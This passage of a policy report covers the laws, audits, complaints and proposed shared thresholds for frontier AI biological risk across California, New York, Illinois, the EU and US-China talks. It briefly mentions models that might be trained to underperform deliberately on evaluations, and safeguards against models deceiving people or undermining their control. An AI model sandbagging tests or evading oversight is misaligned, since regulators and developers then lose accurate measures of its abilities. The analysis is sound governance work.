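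New York and Illinois followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will let the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* identifies it as the first state law to require annual audits by independent third parties. The auditors will check whether a company followed its safety framework. The company must publish a summary and give the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. But the audits do not begin until 2028, and a company that followed its framework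 could pass even if the framework's biological threshold was far too high.

The European Union comes closest to judging the threshold itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The framework must address chemical and biological weapons, among other risks, and companies must explain what level of risk they accept and why. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

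| Law | Main duties apply from | Who can penalise | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general | Whether the company published and followed its own framework and reported honestly |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general | Much the same |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | State attorney general | Much the same, with an annual outside audit |
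| EU AI Act and code | August 2025 | European Commission | Whether the company assessed and reduced the risk adequately |

The penalties differ even more than the duties. In California, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.002 per cent of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion. But the European Commission would first have to show that the company's assessment of biological risk was inadequate, and it would face the same shortage of good tests as the developers.

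American research funders are in a stronger position than the state attorneys general. Under the research policy of July 2026, an agency can withdraw a laboratory's funding, and the government wrote the definition the laboratory must follow. AI developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, who may want them to release models sooner.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to replace differing state rules with a single national policy. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" to oppose state laws while passing no federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Wiener's earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits. Wiener dropped the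 audits from SB 53 but thought they might return under California's next governor.

### Complaints and investigations

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under the law. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or undermining their control. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think this one could.

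OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project replied that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires little of companies beyond honesty about a plan they chose themselves. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

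No fine or lawsuit under SB 53, and no decision on this complaint, appears in the public record as of November 2026. This does not show that OpenAI complied, since the attorney general may have investigated privately or not at all. The dispute was about cybersecurity, but a biological threshold could easily lead to a similar one. If an official had accused Anthropic of ignoring its April 2026 wording, the company could have replied that its policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting that wording.

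In September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry covering several AI developers, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Commission enforces consumer protection law and can act against companies that deceive the public, so in principle it could treat a false safety claim as deception. However, an inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, and the Commission has no biological threshold of its own to apply.

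### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and create a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

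Keeping these promises would still be a real change for some of the companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored only 10 per cent for outside audits in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. The effect of the audits will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a review of its policy about once a year, but limits it to whether the company followed its procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that the required executives had signed a decision about a biological threshold without assessing whether the decision was correct.

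Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could see unpublished results before a release, when their objections might still change the decision. They would have more influence if they could also publish their conclusions, but in 2025 none of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

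Anthropic has since promised to let reviewers of its risk reports publish their disagreements, as long as they protect confidential information. It will also exclude reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its choice of reviewers. But the policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A model that crosses only a biological threshold does not trigger the requirement, though the trust can request a review and Anthropic can commission one voluntarily.

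## Conditions for a shared list or threshold

An auditor who checks an AI company against its own framework does not have to ask whether the framework is strict enough. Outsiders could judge that more easily if several companies or governments accepted the same rule. The history of treaties, export controls, research policies and company frameworks suggests seven conditions that would help a list or threshold become a common basis for control:

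1. It triggers review or declaration, and leaves the ban to purpose.
2. It is a minimum, and anyone may be stricter.
3. It comes with an agreed way of measuring.
4. A standing body can amend it quickly.
5. Those who accept it gain something, such as access or assistance.
6. Its authors can hold back sensitive detail while the rule stays public.
7. Someone outside can check compliance.

An arrangement can work without meeting all of these conditions. The Australia Group, for instance, has no outside inspectors, but its members largely trust one another. An arrangement between rivals such as the United States and China would need to meet more of the conditions.

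### Triggering review instead of a ban

A list used for review or declaration can include doubtful entries without doing much harm. It also doesn't have to be complete if a ban based on purpose covers whatever the list omits. Governments have accepted lists of this kind before. The chemical weapons treaty uses its schedules mainly for declarations and inspections, and even hostile governments have agreed to report certain diseases under the International Health Regulations.

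Critics can object that a declaration stops nobody and that the ban behind it is hard to apply. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, gives an example from 1996, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft. Members of the BWC could not agree on whether the treaty covered insects.

Bijl and her co-authors would keep the treaty's wording and add signs that an outsider can observe. Assessors would rate a facility from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and the average would put it in one of four tiers. A facility in the worst tier could face an international investigation, but the rating would not be a direct accusation that a government is making weapons.

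Averaging the scores can hide a serious problem. A laboratory that held dangerous agents without justification but had excellent paperwork could score 4, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 1.75. That is close to the tier for peaceful laboratories with inconsistent safety practices. Assessors who went by the worst score would catch this laboratory, but they would also suspect a poor hospital with bad records. The ratings would therefore be more useful for deciding which facilities to visit first than as evidence of intent.

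AI developers already use one test to decide when a model needs closer review and another to decide whether to proceed with it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a company first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If it does, the company asks whether its safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further. Companies and governments could agree on when this second review is needed, while each kept its own rule on release. This would be much easier than agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, a question the Forum thinks needs wide public discussion.

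### A minimum that anyone may exceed

A shared minimum lets cautious governments act early without delaying the others. The United States, for example, controls the export of some pathogens that the Australia Group does not list, and did not have to persuade the other members first.

Companies have another reason to want a shared threshold. A company may find it hard to keep a fixed baseline if its competitors do not. But if it adjusts its baseline to match theirs, small added dangers can accumulate, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed minimum that all companies accepted would reduce both problems.

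One objection to a shared minimum is that the least willing member will set it. Suppose one company would add safeguards when a model doubles a novice's chance of success, and another only when it increases that chance fivefold. They might agree on fivefold, and the more careful company could then use the agreement to justify relaxing its own rule. Members could promise on joining not to weaken their existing rules, but Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause shows that such promises may not last.

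### Measuring and amending

In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. The same month, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy required no particular response because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. If the companies had shared a threshold and test, both would have had to add safeguards.

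A shared list or threshold needs more than agreed wording. The US research policy of 2026, for example, uses the term "substantial risk" without defining it. An agreed test can also do harm if it stays in use after the best models score near its maximum. A company that knew a test was coming could also train its model to do well on it, or to do badly on purpose.

A shared threshold would therefore need a body that could replace a test within months. The Australia Group can change its lists between meetings if nobody objects by a deadline, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for its schedules. But governments may be reluctant to let experts change their obligations this quickly, and a fast procedure can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it. Members could guard against weakening by making the rule harder to relax than to tighten. For example, a stricter test might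 take effect after 90 days unless a third of members objected, while a looser one would need a vote of all members.

Frequent amendments also make measurement inconsistent, because evaluators can't compare this year's score with last year's if the test has changed. Statisticians have the same problem when they revise a price index, and they usually calculate the old and new versions side by side for a while. Evaluators could do the same with AI models, but they would have to run two tests.

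### Something in return

Governments usually accept controls only when they get something in return. The promise of scientific cooperation drew many countries into the BWC, and India joined the Australia Group partly for access to controlled goods. AI companies that sign the European code of practice gain a recognised way to show that they comply with the law.

Rewards can attract members who want the benefit and intend to ignore the rule. They can also conflict with the freedom to be stricter, because a government that promises access to materials may later refuse a shipment it considers dangerous. Members of the BWC have argued about this for decades. One way to avoid the conflict is to offer benefits that do not depend on any exporter's permission, such as training, disease surveillance and better laboratory safety. Bijl and colleagues want to tie their ratings to such help, because many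 low- and middle-income countries lack the resources to meet the standards.

### Secrecy and outside checks

A public rule needs to state what it covers, where the threshold lies and what happens when someone crosses it, but it can leave out the test questions and any database of dangerous DNA sequences. DNA manufacturers already keep such details out of their public rules. Publishing a developer's test questions would be risky and would make them useless for testing.

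Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct, and a company or government can call something sensitive merely because it is embarrassing. Outside checks have problems too. Bijl and colleagues expect governments to fear espionage, as the United States did in 2001, and the BWC has no trained auditors.

These two conditions conflict. Assessors cannot judge a test without seeing its questions, but each person who sees them might leak them. Within one country, a few vetted assessors could read everything and publish only their conclusions. Rival countries are unlikely to trust each other's assessors, so they would need another arrangement.

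Suppose American and Chinese institutes each wrote a secret set of questions to the same public specification. Both could then test several older models whose weights anyone can download. If the models received similar scores on both sets, the institutes would have some evidence that their tests were equally hard, without seeing each other's questions. But neither could tell whether the other had honestly reported its results for an unreleased model.

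### An invented entry

Suppose governments considered adding this entry to an activity list: "A laboratory must declare, before starting, any work likely to make a human-infecting virus resistant to a licensed vaccine."

| Condition | Result | What the entry still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers review or declaration | Passes | Nothing |
| Sets a minimum | Passes in part | A sentence allowing stricter national rules |
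| Agreed measurement | Fails | A figure for "likely", a virus to compare with and a definition of "resistant" |
| Quick amendment | Passes in part | A body to settle doubtful cases and update the definitions |
| Something in return | Fails | A benefit, such as help with laboratory safety |
| Protects sensitive detail | Passes in part | A rule on who may read the declarations |
| Outside check | Fails | Someone to compare declarations with grants and publications, and to ask questions |

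Governments could publish the entry safely because it names no organism and describes no method. The declarations are more sensitive because together they would show which experiments specialists expect to succeed.

The missing measurement would do the most damage. For example, laboratories in each of two countries might plan 20 similar projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of producing a resistant virus. If one government takes "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent and the other takes it to mean more than 5 per cent, the first country's laboratories will declare nothing and the second's will declare all 20 projects. Anyone who compared the declarations would conclude that the more careful country was doing more dangerous work. Its government might then adopt the 50 per cent reading to avoid suspicion.

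### The common floor for AI models

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for a shared AI threshold. Their common floor is a minimum threshold, with a shared procedure for measuring it, that any company may exceed. Outsiders could immediately use it to compare and audit companies, and a regulator with the necessary powers could enforce it later.

They consider a floor for the lower biological level achievable in principle, because companies already describe that level in similar terms. There is much less to base a floor on at the upper level, partly because OpenAI's published evaluations do not show how it would measure its Critical level, and partly because many current tests concentrate on help to novices. A floor covering help to experts and novel weapons would need a separate, higher trigger.

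Even for the lower level, they offer only a target specification, which describes a measurement they want but cannot yet make. Experts would estimate, as a range, how much a model raised the chance of success at each stage of an attack. A computer would then run many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. A model would cross the floor if more than one in ten simulations showed an overall increase above a figure chosen beforehand, such as a doubling. The increase would also have to come from the stages that now stop most attackers.

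Under this rule, uncertainty alone can put a model over the floor. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial can illustrate the arithmetic, although the trial did not measure a whole attack. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 14 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2, so the result would cross the floor. A larger trial with the same best estimate but a range from 1.1 to 1.8 would put that chance below 1 per cent, so its result would not cross the floor.

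This feature is attractive because it would give a company that wanted to avoid restrictions a reason to pay for better evidence. The company would also have a reason to choose experts who gave low estimates and narrow ranges, so someone outside it would need to select the panel. Nobody could check the experts' figures against events, so the final number could easily look more reliable than it was.

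The expert estimates do not exist yet. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act, and SaferAI is responsible for its risk modelling. There is also no one to enforce a shared minimum standard. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a shared minimum, though the European code of practice or a later Californian law could change that.

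Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that their floor concerns attacks far larger than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's legal definition of catastrophe. A model below the floor could therefore still help someone cause a catastrophe under that definition, so the floor would have to supplement such laws rather than replace them.

### Industry and government institutes

The Frontier Model Forum could probably get large American developers to use the same test sooner than governments could, since most of them are already members. It has called for more consistent practice across the industry and suggested that each developer keep its standards at least as strict as the current general level. Under this approach, developers would share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to make the comparison possible. But if the whole industry relaxed its safeguards,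 the standard would fall too. The Forum left open which baseline to use, and as an industry body it cannot provide an outside check on its own members.

Government institutes are better placed to do that. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test the same models together to find out why different teams get different results. The exercises they had published by July 2025 covered subjects such as fraud, cybersecurity and answers in different languages, but not biology.

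This is useful preparation for an agreed measurement, and the institutes could keep biological test questions confidential. But the network cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and China was not among its founders. If its members adopted a test, they would still need national laws to enforce it and a way to include Chinese developers.

### Appeals for worldwide bans

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations called on governments to agree on enforceable international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The organisers included CeSIA, a French AI safety centre whose staff member Markov Grey later supervised the common-floor project. One example they gave was a ban on deploying AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

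An absolute ban is easy to explain and may attract public support, but this ban depends on what counts as help. Any model that can teach undergraduate biology helps a little. The organisers left the exact red lines to governments, so the call did not include a test for what counts. Companies and governments also have more reason to dispute the definition when it triggers a ban than when it triggers a review.

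No such agreement appears to have been announced by late November 2026. President Trump said that month that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American public broadcaster. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI.)

The Trump administration has nevertheless made its own worldwide appeals about biology. In September 2025 the president told the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work. American diplomats have since questioned references to legally binding measures in the Working Group's draft. When the administration banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in July 2026,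 the health department urged other countries to end such research too.

If other governments accepted that appeal, they would adopt a ban that does not define the level of risk it covers, with no international body to interpret it. Some would also get little in return. The American policy bars funding for work in "countries of concern" whatever rules those countries adopt, so agreeing would not make China eligible for that money. No other government is known to have adopted the American definition. Governments could more easily accept a request to declare work expected to produce any of the policy's seven outcomes, because they could agree without stopping any research.

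### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

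Biology may be on the agenda. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, published during the visit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be a modest start toward an agreed method of measurement.

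So far the incident channel has no agreed trigger. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the White House had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a threshold for telling each other about them. He thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

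Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA noted that no written statement included this agreement, so nobody can check either country's conduct against an agreed text. As of 24 November, there appear to be no published reports of a separate November round of the dialogue.

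The United States is also unlikely to offer China better access to AI technology in exchange for accepting a threshold, since it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments could instead warn each other, starting with a short list of events to report, such as the theft of a model that its developer treats as above a biological threshold. They would not need to agree on how to set the threshold, because the developer would already have set it. But a government might hide an embarrassing theft, and the other would have little way of finding out.
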